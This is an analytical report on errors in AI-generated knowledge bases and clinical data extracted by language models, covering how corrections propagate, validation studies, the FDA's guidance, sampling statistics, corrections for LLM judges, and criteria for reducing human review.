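When a model rereads its own wiki, the owner can at least correct the pages it will read next. xAI has no such control over copies of Grokipedia in systems that other companies run. How soon a correction reaches them depends on the kind of copy:

| Copy of the false claim | When the correction arrives |
|---|---|
| Page that a chatbot opens while answering | With the next question |
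| Stored copy in a search engine | When the search engine next reads the page |
| Downloaded collection of articles | When someone downloads a new version |
| Knowledge in a model's weights | Possibly when the developer trains the model again |
| Another website that repeated the claim | When its owner notices and corrects it |

Some copies are meant to preserve old text. *What did Elon change?* includes a full download of Grokipedia's articles, which is valuable for studying the site but also preserves its errors from 2025. Savage links to an archived copy of his uncorrected entry as evidence of what it said. A program that collects web pages for training might take in such a copy without the accompanying explanation.

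A chatbot cannot update an answer it has already given. If a recruiter asked about Savage in January and copied the false accusation into a file, Grok's later correction would not change the file, and the recruiter would have no reason to ask again.

Deleting a false claim from Grokipedia can make a copy of it elsewhere look more trustworthy. Suppose Grokipedia wrongly said that Maria Lindqvist studied in Bergen, a trade magazine repeated the claim without naming its source, and Grok then deleted it from Grokipedia. The magazine would now look like independent evidence. If Grok later searched the web for facts about Lindqvist, it might find the magazine and restore the error.

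A public list of corrections would reduce the problem if other systems used it. Each entry would need to give the false statement and when and why it was removed, so that a search company could read the page again and a developer could exclude older copies from training. Grokipedia once had a public feed of its edits, which the Tow Center used for its analysis. DiResta and Robertson found that the feed stopped working between mid-January and early March, several weeks before the corrections stopped.

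## Patient data extracted from clinical records

Charlie Savage found the false accusation in Grokipedia because the article had his name on it. Patients are unlikely to find and report errors about themselves in a research database, because hospitals and data companies usually remove their names before researchers see the records. Researchers use these databases to compare how long patients live on different drugs, and drug companies submit some of the results to regulators, so a wrong entry can affect how later patients are treated.

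Databases built from clinical records are mostly tables, with a row for each patient and a column for each variable, such as the date of diagnosis. Trained people have long filled in the difficult columns by reading doctors' notes, but language models now do a growing share of this work.

### From doctors' notes to variables

Hospitals keep some facts, such as dates of birth and laboratory values, in fixed fields, but most of the rest is free text. *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* (Cohen, 2025) puts the share of unstructured data at 80%. Cohen is an oncologist at Flatiron Health, a New York company that collects records of more than five million cancer patients. *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data* (Estevez, Benedum and colleagues, 2022) lists diagnosis dates, treatments and tumour markers among the facts that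 often exist only as text. A tumour marker is a feature of the cancer, such as a mutation, that can indicate which drug will work. Researchers also want to know about progression, meaning whether and when the cancer grew or spread.

Extracting such facts takes judgement. Suppose a scan on 3 March raises the suspicion of lung cancer, a surgeon takes a tissue sample on 10 March, the laboratory confirms cancer on 14 March, and a note from June says "diagnosed in early March". The people who extract the data, called abstractors, follow written rules on which date counts as the date of diagnosis. They also have a lot to read. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) studied 5,939 patients in North Carolina who had a median of 202 reports each. A case takes a registrar several hours, and research-ready data from a state registry can be up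 to three years late.

Some datasets already come straight from models. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes one that Gemini models extracted from hospital discharge summaries. Three doctors checked a sample against the original text and found 92.2% to 99.8% of the items correct, depending on the section of the summary. They did not correct these entries. Discharge summaries are fairly easy sources because a doctor has already gathered the main facts in one document. The reviewers also saw the model's answer beside the text, which may have made them more willing to accept it than if they had first written their own.

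### Flatiron's three tests

In *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025) proposed the VALID framework, a set of tests for cancer data extracted by language models. They work at Flatiron, which sells such data. Cohen, who helped develop the framework, says it is partly meant to assure clients that the data suit their needs, and that Flatiron no longer releases a new machine-extracted dataset without applying the framework.

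In a study of progression, Flatiron Health had two abstractors read the same records independently, then used one abstractor's answers as the reference for scoring both the other abstractor and the model. The second abstractor's score shows how much abstractors normally disagree. If that abstractor gets an F1 of 0.90 and the model gets 0.88, the model is close to human practice, although neither score is close to perfect.

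**Automated checks for implausible records** look for contradictions, such as a treatment that starts before the diagnosis. Cohen warns that a date a few days off can put events in the wrong order, even if the variable looks accurate enough by itself. Like schema checks, these checks miss plausible errors, such as a wrong date that doesn't change the order of events.

In a replication test, researchers repeat an analysis on data the model extracted and compare the result with one from human-abstracted data or another trusted source. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* had already applied this approach to older machine-learning programs. Cohen considers the test necessary because small errors in several variables can add up, and because a model that is accurate on average may be less accurate for a particular drug or group of patients.

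Ward, Qian and colleagues, in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer (PC) Real-World Dataset* (2026), applied all three tests to Flatiron's data on 373,524 men with prostate cancer. For the first test, pairs of abstractors read the records of 349 to 500 patients per variable.

| Measure | Model's data compared with abstractors' |
|---|---|
| F1 for first diagnosis and its date | 2.1% lower |
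| F1 for spread to other organs and its date | 2.1% lower |
| F1 for whether the cancer still responded to hormone treatment | 0.5% lower |
| Share of patients with more than one line of therapy while it still responded | 3.3% higher |
| Median survival on one group of drugs | 25.3 months, compared with 24.4 |
| Median survival on another group of drugs | 15.8 months, compared with 15.9 |

The fourth row is a plausibility check. A line of therapy is a course of treatment that usually continues until it stops working, so few patients should need a second one while their cancer still responds to hormone treatment. The excess of such patients suggests that the model sometimes got the order of events wrong.

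For a study of survival on these drugs, the model's data seem nearly interchangeable with the abstractors'. But Ward and colleagues give only the gaps in F1, not the scores. A model 2% behind an abstractor who scores 0.95 is much more useful than one 2% behind an abstractor who scores 0.75. If both datasets draw on the same records, as seems likely, a doctor's mistake would appear in both, and replication wouldn't detect it.

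A matching median can also hide errors. If the model records a drug for patients who never took it, and they live about as long as those who did, median survival barely changes, but a study of who receives the drug would be wrong.

The public evidence on progression is thinner. *Using large language models for scalable extraction of real-world progression events* (Cohen, Krismer and Magee, 2025) compared a model with human abstractors across 14 cancers. According to its summary, which gives no figures, the model approached human performance, and estimates of progression-free survival were nearly identical.

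### Models and people on the same variables

*Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026), a study from University Hospital Basel, provides a comparison by researchers who were not selling a dataset. Pairs of medical students and doctors read 400 German radiology reports, and a senior oncologist settled any disagreements within a pair. The researchers then tested five open models on 300 of the reports, using the hospital's own computers. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120b, the best of them overall.

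| Variable | Agreement between two people | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis (spread of the cancer) at a given site | 96.6% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Original type of tumour | 91.5% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Response to treatment | 76.2% | 86.0% | 78.3% |

Two abstractors disagreed about treatment response in almost a quarter of the reports, so a model can't reasonably be expected to match every entry by a single abstractor. The best model agreed with each abstractor about as often as they agreed with each other, but it was 7.7 points less accurate at judging response.

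The scoring somewhat favoured the two people, because any answer they agreed on counted as correct. If they made the same mistake, a model that avoided it was marked wrong. Passweg and colleagues therefore had two senior oncologists recheck the cases where the best model disagreed, without knowing where each answer came from.

The pass mark was generous for metastases. A model passed if its accuracy was clearly no more than five percentage points below that of humans. Passweg and colleagues chose this margin to identify models worth developing, not as a limit for clinical safety. Llama 3.3 passed with an accuracy of 95.7%, although its error rate of 4.3% was almost three times the human rate of 1.6%.

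Progression was harder for the models. When the researchers reduced the task to whether the cancer had progressed, 22% to 30% of the progressions the models reported were false, compared with 3% for the people. Such errors would make a drug appear to fail earlier than it did. This doesn't necessarily contradict Flatiron's result, because Flatiron optimised a commercial Anthropic model for the task, while the Basel researchers used open models without further training and gave them one report at a time. But without Flatiron's figures, an outsider can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

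*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between people and models. Models answered 4,214 questions about 25 heart patients, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 handling the harder questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 the easier ones. Two certified abstractors agreed on about 98% of the answers before discussing the rest. The models matched the agreed answer exactly in 87% of cases and partly in another 2%.

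Accuracy averaged 96% on whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event, but only 62% on when something happened. The models got the arrival time right for only 20% of patients. A triage note, an ambulance record and a bill may each give a different time, and an abstractor has to work out which one the registry requires. The models had instructions to decline when unsure, but they declined to answer only 5% of the timing questions. A program that relied on the model to send doubtful cases to a person would therefore have missed most of these errors.

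Matheson and colleagues didn't record how often the abstractors agreed on each type of question, so the 98% may not apply to arrival times. Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, a company with its own abstractors, and the other two advise it. They are no more neutral than Flatiron's researchers, though they may have an interest in the opposite result.

Dates were also a weak point in the much larger study by Fuchs and colleagues, which had no company backing. The best models gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment in about 55% of cases and came within 30 days in about 85%. They had some help, because the researchers used the registry's diagnosis date to select which reports the models read. The study had no second registrar's dates for comparison, so some of the 45% that didn't match exactly may reflect mistakes in the registry or differences in how people apply its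 rules.

A one-month error in the diagnosis date hardly matters for finding patients who might join a trial, but it matters a lot for measuring survival from diagnosis if the model tends to err in one direction. If the model always recorded the diagnosis a month late, every patient's measured survival would be a month too short, which is more than the difference in survival between some cancer drugs.

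In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, four clinicians each reviewed ten patients from the raw records and ten by correcting a model's answers, which linked to the source text. They were more accurate when they corrected the model. The study is small, but it suggests that unaided human review isn't the best standard available. It doesn't support removing the reviewers, because human verification was still essential in this workflow.

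### A marker that one patient in ten has

Overall accuracy can make data on a rare condition look much better than they are. Suppose 10,000 patients have a type of cancer, 10% of them have a certain tumour marker, and a program extracts the marker from their records. The program's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 95%. Its specificity is also 95%, meaning that it correctly records no marker for 95% of the patients without one.

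| Program's answer | Patients with the marker | Patients without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |
| Marker absent | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The program is right about 95% of all patients, but 450 of the 1,400 it selects, or 32%, don't have the marker. This is because the 5% error rate applies to 9,000 patients without the marker and only 1,000 with it. The share of selected patients without the marker would rise to 84% if only 1% of all patients had it, and fall to 5% if half did.

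The Basel study contains a real case much like this one. Only 193 of the 2,634 sites assessed (7%) had a metastasis. Recall in the table below was calculated from the other published figures.

| Reader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 87% | about 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.6% | 91% | about 75% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.7% | 65% | about 92% |

Llama 3.3 found as many metastases as the people did, but 35% of those it reported were false. The most accurate model missed a quarter of the real ones. Although both models were more than 95% accurate, a researcher using them to select patients with metastases would wrongly include some patients or leave some out, depending on the model.

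The rarest markers may have too few cases to measure sensitivity. *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of Electronic Health Records* (Manghnani, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a poster by the data company Tempus, had four or fewer cases for some rare gene fusions in lung cancer. A model that found all four cases could still have a true sensitivity below 50%.

### From false positives to a wrong treatment effect

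Suppose researchers use the 1,400 selected patients to compare a drug that targets the marker with standard treatment. Among patients who really have the marker, 80% survive a year on the new drug and 60% on standard treatment, so the true benefit is 20 percentage points.

In the simplest case, the false positives are equally common in both treatment groups, and 60% of them survive with or without the new drug. Survival on the drug then appears to be 74%, and its measured benefit falls from 20 points to 14. This error might lead researchers to reject a useful drug, but it is unlikely to lead them to approve a useless one.

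In practice, though, the doctors usually knew the correct test result, even if the program misread it, so they would have given the new drug mostly to patients with the marker. Suppose 700 of the 950 true cases received it, while the other 250 and all 450 false positives received standard treatment. Almost two thirds of the comparison group would then lack the marker, and the result would depend on how well patients without the marker do on standard treatment.

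| Patients in the comparison | Survival on the new drug | Survival on standard treatment | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with the marker | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| False positives in both groups, 60% survive | 80% falls to 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| False positives only on standard treatment, 75% survive | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False positives only on standard treatment, 45% survive | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

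The same 450 mistakes can halve the apparent benefit or increase it by half. Adding patients would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A replication test could detect the problem for a drug whose effect is already known from a clinical trial, but researchers mostly want such data for questions that no trial has answered.

Error rates can also differ between groups of patients because their records differ. Suppose 60% of patients at each of two hospitals had a marker test. One hospital types the results into its notes, and the program finds 95% of them. The other scans letters from outside laboratories, and the program finds only 80%. The database will show testing rates of 57% and 48%, and a researcher may conclude that the second hospital neglects its patients. A program that found only 80% at both hospitals would miss more tests overall, but it would show a rate of 48% at both.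 Both rates would be too low, but the comparison would be correct.

The same could happen with race or income, if poorer patients more often move between clinics and have scattered records. Estevez and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy separately for demographic groups. *Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data* (Mbah, Ho and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed inequalities among women with advanced breast cancer twice, once with model-extracted data on 25,055 patients and once with human-abstracted data on 8,530. The figures below are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

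| Comparison | Model's data | Abstractors' data |
|---|---|---|
| Marker testing, Black and White patients | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Marker testing, most and least affluent areas | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Death, Black and White patients | 1.27 | 1.34 |
| Death, highest- and lowest-income areas | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Death, rural areas | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Death, predominantly Black neighbourhoods | 1.33 | 1.38 |

Both datasets lead to the same conclusions. Three of the model's ratios are closer to 1 than the abstractors' and three are further away, so the model doesn't consistently understate or exaggerate inequality. This comparison is better evidence than an average accuracy figure, but it comes from Flatiron's own staff and doesn't include error rates by group. The abstractors' ratio for death among Black patients has an uncertainty range of 1.21 to 1.48, so a moderate distortion would be hard to detect.

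### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States, and a 2016 law opened the way for it to consider more evidence from routine care. Two FDA guidance documents are relevant to data extracted from patient records. They are not legally binding, and companies may propose other methods.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce data on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It mentions the processing of large sets of health records as an example, but leaves out drug discovery and purely administrative uses. The document has seven steps:

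1. Define the question, for example whether a drug helps patients with a certain marker.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what exactly the model does to help answer the question, such as selecting the patients.
3. Assess the risk of using the model for this purpose.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
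7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

How accurate a model must be and how much oversight it needs depend on the risk and the context of use, so a model isn't approved as "accurate" in general. On this principle, a model that only suggests patients for a person to check should need less evidence than one whose entries go directly into a survival analysis. The FDA also wants the data used to develop a model to be accurate, complete and traceable, and to include enough representative patients.

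The FDA released the document as a draft in January 2025, marked as not for implementation. The US health department's website still listed it as a draft in late July 2026.

The second document, on health records and insurance claims, is further along. The FDA published a draft in 2021 and the final version in July 2024. OHDSI (2023), an international network of researchers who work with health records, read the draft as letting researchers deal with wrongly classified patients either by reviewing every selected case or by estimating how often the classification is wrong.

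In the marker example, the first option means reading 1,400 records instead of 10,000. If the reviewers made no mistakes, this would remove all 450 false positives and prevent the distorted comparisons described above. It would not find the 50 missed patients, whose records are among the other 8,600. This seems a sensible use of human review for rare markers, because most of the errors are in a small group of records that is easy to identify.

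The second option takes less reading but needs more care. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* notes that checking even a subset of records takes a lot of time and money, and that statistical methods can help researchers learn more from that subset. A single error rate for the whole database would not be enough to correct the treatment comparison. Researchers would have to estimate the rate separately for patients on each drug, because nearly all the false positives may be in one group.

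## Measuring accuracy and deciding when human review can stop

Researchers can check a subset of patient records to estimate how many of the others are wrong. The same method works for any knowledge base that is too large to read. The number of facts they need to check depends on the accuracy they want to demonstrate and hardly at all on the size of the knowledge base.

### Random samples and their margins

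The simplest way to estimate precision is to have people check a random sample of facts against their sources and calculate the share that are correct. Another sample would give a slightly different share, so the estimate needs a confidence interval. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true precision for at least 95% of samples.

The textbook formula for such intervals is unreliable when errors are rare. If people check 100 facts and find no errors, the formula gives an error rate of zero with no uncertainty. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) therefore recommends exact intervals, which are calculated directly from the probability of drawing each number of errors. For 100 facts with no errors, the exact interval reaches up to 3.6%. Exact intervals tend to be slightly wider than necessary, but here that is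 safer than being too narrow.

A short calculation gives the sample size for a test in which people find no errors at all. If the precision is p, the chance that n random facts are all correct is p^n. The sample is large enough if a knowledge base that only just had precision p would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

p^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

For a precision of 99%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so people need to check 299 facts. The last column below gives the sample size needed if they find one error.

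| Precision to support | Facts to check, no errors found | Facts to check, one error found |
|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

People must set in advance how many facts to check and how many errors to allow. If they keep drawing facts until they get 299 correct ones in a row, a poor knowledge base will eventually pass. Requiring 299 correct facts with no errors also rejects many good knowledge bases. One with a precision of 99.5% meets the 99% standard but has only a 22% chance of passing (0.995^299 = 0.22). It would be more likely to pass a test that uses a larger sample and allows a few errors.

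### Sampling by entity and by type

Randomly sampled facts are slow to check because each one is about something new. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) timed experts as they checked whether a program had correctly linked 11,184 names in medical abstracts to entries in standard vocabularies. A link took about 13 seconds to check if the previous one was for the same name, and about 25 seconds if it was for a different name.

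They therefore sampled groups of links with the same name, choosing large groups more often than small ones, and checked up to five links in each. After checking 2,749 links in just over 13 hours, they estimated an accuracy of 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 percentage points. Checking the same number in random order would have taken almost 19 hours.

The 29% saving applies only if both methods need the same number of links. By the textbook formula, a simple random sample would reach the published margin of error with about 134 links, or less than an hour's work. Links in a group tend to be right or wrong together, so each extra link from a group adds less information, but this explains only part of the difference. Even if every group were entirely right or entirely wrong, the study's 1,044 groups should give a margin of about 1.7 points, so the published margin seems too wide. The study is therefore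 better evidence of how long checking takes than of how many facts to check.

False merges are a better reason to sample by entity, because a reviewer who sees all of Maria Lindqvist's facts together will probably notice that they combine two people, one who makes microscopes and one who recorded the Bach suites.

Accuracy also varies between types of fact. Martinelli and colleagues divided the links into five groups and estimated accuracy at 97.9% for bacteria and microbiomes but 85.1% for chemicals and genes. Their overall figure is an average weighted by each group's share of all links, so it is the wrong figure for someone who needs only the chemicals.

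A general sample reveals almost nothing about rare facts. Suppose 2,000 of a knowledge base's million facts are about dangerous drug interactions. A random sample of 299 facts has a 55% chance of including none of them. If errors in these facts could injure someone, people need to draw a separate sample of about 299 from the 2,000.

### Testing recall from the source texts

Samples of stored facts can't reveal omissions, so a recall test has to start from the source texts. People draw random passages, list the facts in each without looking at the knowledge base, and then search it for those facts. If they find 180 of 200, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 94%. The real uncertainty is larger if the facts come from only a few passages, since a program that fails on a passage may miss every fact in it.

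The sample has to include documents that the program failed to process. An evaluation of synthesis recipes extracted with GPT-4o left out papers with blank or malformed output, which made recall look better than it was.

Gao and Metaxas automated the search by having a language model check whether a graph's triples contained a given target fact. This saves time but still requires a good list of target facts. *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text* (Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that lists only one fact per sentence, although many of its sentences state several. A test against such a list would miss most omissions and would count correct facts as errors if they weren't on the list.

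### Correcting the verdicts of an LLM judge

An LLM judge can check far more facts than people can, but the share it flags as wrong is not the true error rate. Suppose a judge flags 60% of wrong facts and 1% of right ones. If 5% of the facts are wrong, it flags 3.95% of them:

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Written for errors, it is:

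true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0395 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.05, which is the true rate.

| True error rate | Share this judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.95% |
| 20% | 12.8% |

This judge overestimates error rates below about 2.4% and underestimates higher ones. So a judged precision of 99%, such as AutoSchemaKG's for Wikipedia, is hard to interpret unless we know the judge's own error rates.

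To measure those rates, people have to label some facts that the judge has also marked. Suppose they label 100 wrong facts and 300 right ones, and the judge flags 60 of the wrong facts and 3 of the right ones. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, the corrected estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, even if the judge read a million facts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten facts of each kind first, then concentrating on the kind that adds more uncertainty, which here would be the right facts.

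For this judge, the correction gains very little. Checking 400 random facts by hand, without the judge, would give a margin of 2.1 points. It would also avoid the need to find 100 wrong facts, which would mean reading about 2,000 facts at an error rate of 5%. Labels for 2,000 random facts would give a margin of 1.0 points on their own, compared with 1.1 points if they were used to correct the judge. The judge would save work mainly if its measured rates could be reused for later versions of the knowledge base.

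*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows why such reuse is risky. Fiedler measured judge quality as the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.59 in the example above. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3. When Fiedler used the same correction for both models in one subject, the result confidently favoured the wrong model.

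Suppose the builders of a knowledge base switch to an extraction model whose errors are subtler, and the judge now detects only 30% of them. If the true error rate is still 5%, the judge flags 2.45% of the facts, and the old correction gives an estimated error rate of 2.5%. The builders would wrongly conclude that the new model had halved the error rate.

Fiedler got more stable results from PPI++. This method takes the error rate that people found in a sample and adjusts it if the judge flags facts more or less often in the whole collection than in that sample. A poor judge therefore does little harm to the estimate, but people have to label new facts for each model.

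### How accurate judges are and which errors they share

Recent tests of judges on triples give mixed results. In *GRID* (2026), a study of graphs extracted from security reports, three human reviewers agreed with 80.6% of a judge's verdicts on 191 extracted links. The published percentages imply that the judge flagged 62 of 75 wrong links (83%) but also 24 of 116 right ones (21%). At those rates, it would flag 24% of the links in a graph where only 5% were wrong. The real false alarm rate may be lower, because the reviewed set may contain an unusually large share of flagged links. The reviewers also saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

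The same judge checked whether facts from the text were in the graph. Reviewers agreed with 91.4% of its verdicts, but they considered nine of the 42 facts it marked as present to be missing. A recall test that relied on this judge could therefore overlook omissions.

*CREATE* (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b to judge whether triples are true. On 346 triples, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false triples) was 0.86. It had particular trouble with facts about little-known people and things, which users would also find hardest to check. For example, it rejected a triple about the musician Rick McPhail because it found no evidence that he existed.

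A second judge helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. As with NELL's components, agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy if both make the same mistakes.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that judges share some blind spots. The study covers the reverse task, in which models turn a small graph into sentences. A human annotator found 12 sentences or short texts that added something the graph did not support, and the two judges, DeepSeek and GLM, flagged only one of them. They did much better on omissions, where DeepSeek found 10 of 11 affected texts and GLM found 9. The sample is very small, and the result may not carry over to extraction. If it does, agreement between two judges is weak evidence that the extracted triples contain no invented facts, such as Maria Lindqvist's studies in Bergen.

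### GPTKB, a knowledge base from a model's memory

GPTKB shows how much a measured error rate depends on the judge. Unlike the knowledge bases discussed so far, it contains facts from a language model's memory, not from documents. For version 2.0, researchers asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the people, places and things in its answers, and so on. A smaller model compared each new name with similar stored ones to decide whether it needed a new entry. The result has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, and the model calls cost $6,992.

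GPTKB has no source text, so nobody can test whether its facts are faithful to a source, and a recall test has no passages to start from. It also stores no references for its facts. The researchers instead compared samples of the facts with what they found on the web. In the table, a "plausible" fact fits the web sources but none of them states it, an "implausible" fact fits them badly, and a "false" fact contradicts them.

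| Who judged | False | 95% interval for false | Implausible | Plausible | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 200 triples | 2.0% | 0.5–5.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| Judge, 1,000 triples | 0.5% | 0.2–1.2% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Judge without descriptions | 7.7% | 6.1–9.5% | 2.0% | 10.3% | 80.0% |

The people's interval corresponds to about 210,000 to 1.9 million false triples in the whole knowledge base. It overlaps with the judge's interval, but if both had applied the same standard, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 20. The judge called fewer triples true than the people did and more of them "plausible", so it was not simply more lenient, and part of the difference may be in how it used the labels. People also disagreed on the labels, with two annotators differing on 10 of 100 triples.

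The last row comes from *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). Normally, the judge also received a short description of the subject, written by a language model. Without these descriptions, it called 7.7% of the triples false, 15 times as many as with them. Some of the extra "false" verdicts are probably mistakes, because a triple about "Munich" could refer to the city or the film. But a description could also make a false triple more convincing. *GPTKB 2.0* acknowledges both possibilities. People could tell them apart by checking the triples whose verdict changed.

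The choice of judge made a similar difference. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 1.7% and 1.4% of triples false, while Llama 4 Scout labeled 19.9% false. The first two wrote their own web searches, whereas Llama used fixed ones, so the gap is not due only to the models.

The earlier version 1.5 used GPT-4.1. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report that a judge rated 19.5% of 1,000 triples false, while people rated 14% of 100 false. This time the judge's error rate was higher than the people's, which is another reason not to apply one version's correction to another.

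Merges were less accurate than the facts. When version 2.0 matched a name to an entity stored under a different name, 9 of 100 sampled merges were false, with an interval of 4% to 16%. Of 100 sampled merges of identical names, 2 were false. The researchers average the two samples to report that 94.5% of merges were correct, but that figure applies to the whole knowledge base only if both kinds of merge are equally common.

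A false merge also causes omissions here. If the program mistakes a new thing for a stored one, it doesn't create an entry for the new thing and may never query the model about it.

Entities missing from Wikidata are worth sampling separately. They make up 37% of GPTKB's entities and are the main reason to use it, since Wikidata covers the rest. People confirmed that 90.5% of them exist, compared with 96% of all entities.

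### What schema checks can catch

Schema checks can cover every fact at almost no cost. Developers often write them in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) as rules about the form of a graph. A program then lists every place where the graph breaks a rule. The table shows some possible rules applied to the Norvik archive.

| Error | Rule | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Norvik Instruments has no founding year | Every company has a founding year | Yes |
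| (Bergen, founded, Norvik Instruments) | Only people found companies | Yes |
| Moen and Berg are both the current chief executive | A company has one current chief executive | Yes |
| The founder and the cellist share a node | A person has one date of birth | Only if the node has both dates |
| (Halden Optics, bought, Norvik Instruments) | Only companies buy companies | No |
| (Maria Lindqvist, studied at, University of Bergen) | Only people study at universities | No |

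A rule can also reject something true, for example if two people run a company together.

Tiwari and colleagues' results show that extracted triples can use permitted relations and still be wrong. They extracted facts from short texts in 19 subject areas. On average, 98% of the triples used a relation from the permitted list, but F1 was only 0.69. For films, the share was also 98%, but precision was 45%. The 98% figure reflects only a check of the relation's name, so good SHACL rules would catch more errors. Some triples marked wrong may also be correct facts in different words, since the test required an exact match.

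*Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* acknowledges this limit in its graph of atomic simulation models. A graph without violations conforms to the rules, but it may still be incomplete or wrong. The graph therefore also stores evidence with each fact. For example, it records which table in the article's appendix gives the number of layers in one model. This makes it much quicker for a person to check a fact that the rules can't test.

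### Which facts to send to people

When people can check only some facts, they should check those where a mistake would cost more than the review:

review if chance of error × harm if the error stays > cost of review

The rule assumes that the reviewer would find and correct the error. If reviewers catch only 90% of errors, the left side shrinks by a tenth.

If an expert costs $60 an hour and needs 25 seconds per fact, as in the study by Martinelli and colleagues, each review costs about $0.42. The harms below are invented.

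| Fact | Harm if wrong | Review if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of a film | $1 | 42% |
| Founding year in a business report | $20 | 2.1% |
| Dangerous drug interaction | $1,000 | 0.04% |

No extraction model is likely to be reliable enough for drug interactions to be accepted without review, so people should check all of them. They can skip checking nearly all the film dates.

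Merges need a lower error threshold for review than single facts because one false merge affects many facts. If a merge would mix up 50 facts and each error would cost $1, review is worthwhile once the chance of a false merge exceeds 0.8%. At the error rate found in GPTKB for merges of different names, every such merge is worth reviewing.

The rule works only if the estimated chance of error is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the facts given 99% confidence are correct. Suppose a program assigns 99% confidence to 10,000 founding years, but only 95% of them are correct. Under the rule, the builders skip the review because a 1% chance of error is below the 2.1% limit. They expect 100 errors and $2,000 of harm, but they get 500 errors and $10,000 of harm. Reviewing all 10,000 founding years would have cost about $4,200.

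Models can be badly calibrated on the questions where they make the most errors. For example, the models that read heart patients' records made the most errors on questions about timing but rarely declined to answer them. Builders can test calibration by grouping facts by the models' stated confidence and having people check a random sample from each group. The highest-confidence group needs the largest sample because its facts are used without review.

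Agreement between several extractions is another signal. Tiwari and colleagues ran three different prompts on each text. Their program accepted a fact if at least two prompts produced it and both names appeared in the text, and it applied other tests to the remaining facts. This filtering raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.69, though two of the prompts reached 0.68 without filtering. Agreement also needs calibration, because a model can misread a text the same way under different prompts.

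People can also review the output at the end. *ThinkEval* (2025), which builds small graphs to test edits to a model's knowledge, used GPT-4o to discard bad triples before a final human check, and estimates that this cut human effort by 70–75%. GPT-4o accepted 71 correct triples and 10 wrong ones, and people could still remove the wrong ones. But it also rejected 12 correct triples, which a final check of the accepted triples would not recover.

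### Evidence for removing human review

A case for autonomy has to be about a particular use, because the same graph may be good enough for finding articles and too unreliable for choosing a treatment. Its builders should set the acceptable error rates before they measure anything. If people currently do the work, their error rate is a sensible comparison. The builders would then need the following evidence:

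1. **Accuracy for each type of fact.** Human samples should give separate limits for precision and recall, with extra samples for rare and high-stakes facts. Merges need their own test.
2. **A test of the downstream use.** The builders run the actual analysis or answer the actual questions twice, once with extracted data and once with human-checked data. The replication test in Flatiron's VALID framework does this for cancer research. A general threshold such as Cai and O'Connor's F1 of 0.92 can't replace it.
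3. **Monitoring.** People check new random samples at regular intervals, and repeat the full tests when the model, its instructions or the kind of source changes.
4. **Provenance.** Every fact leads to the passage that supports it and to the model version and processing step that produced it.
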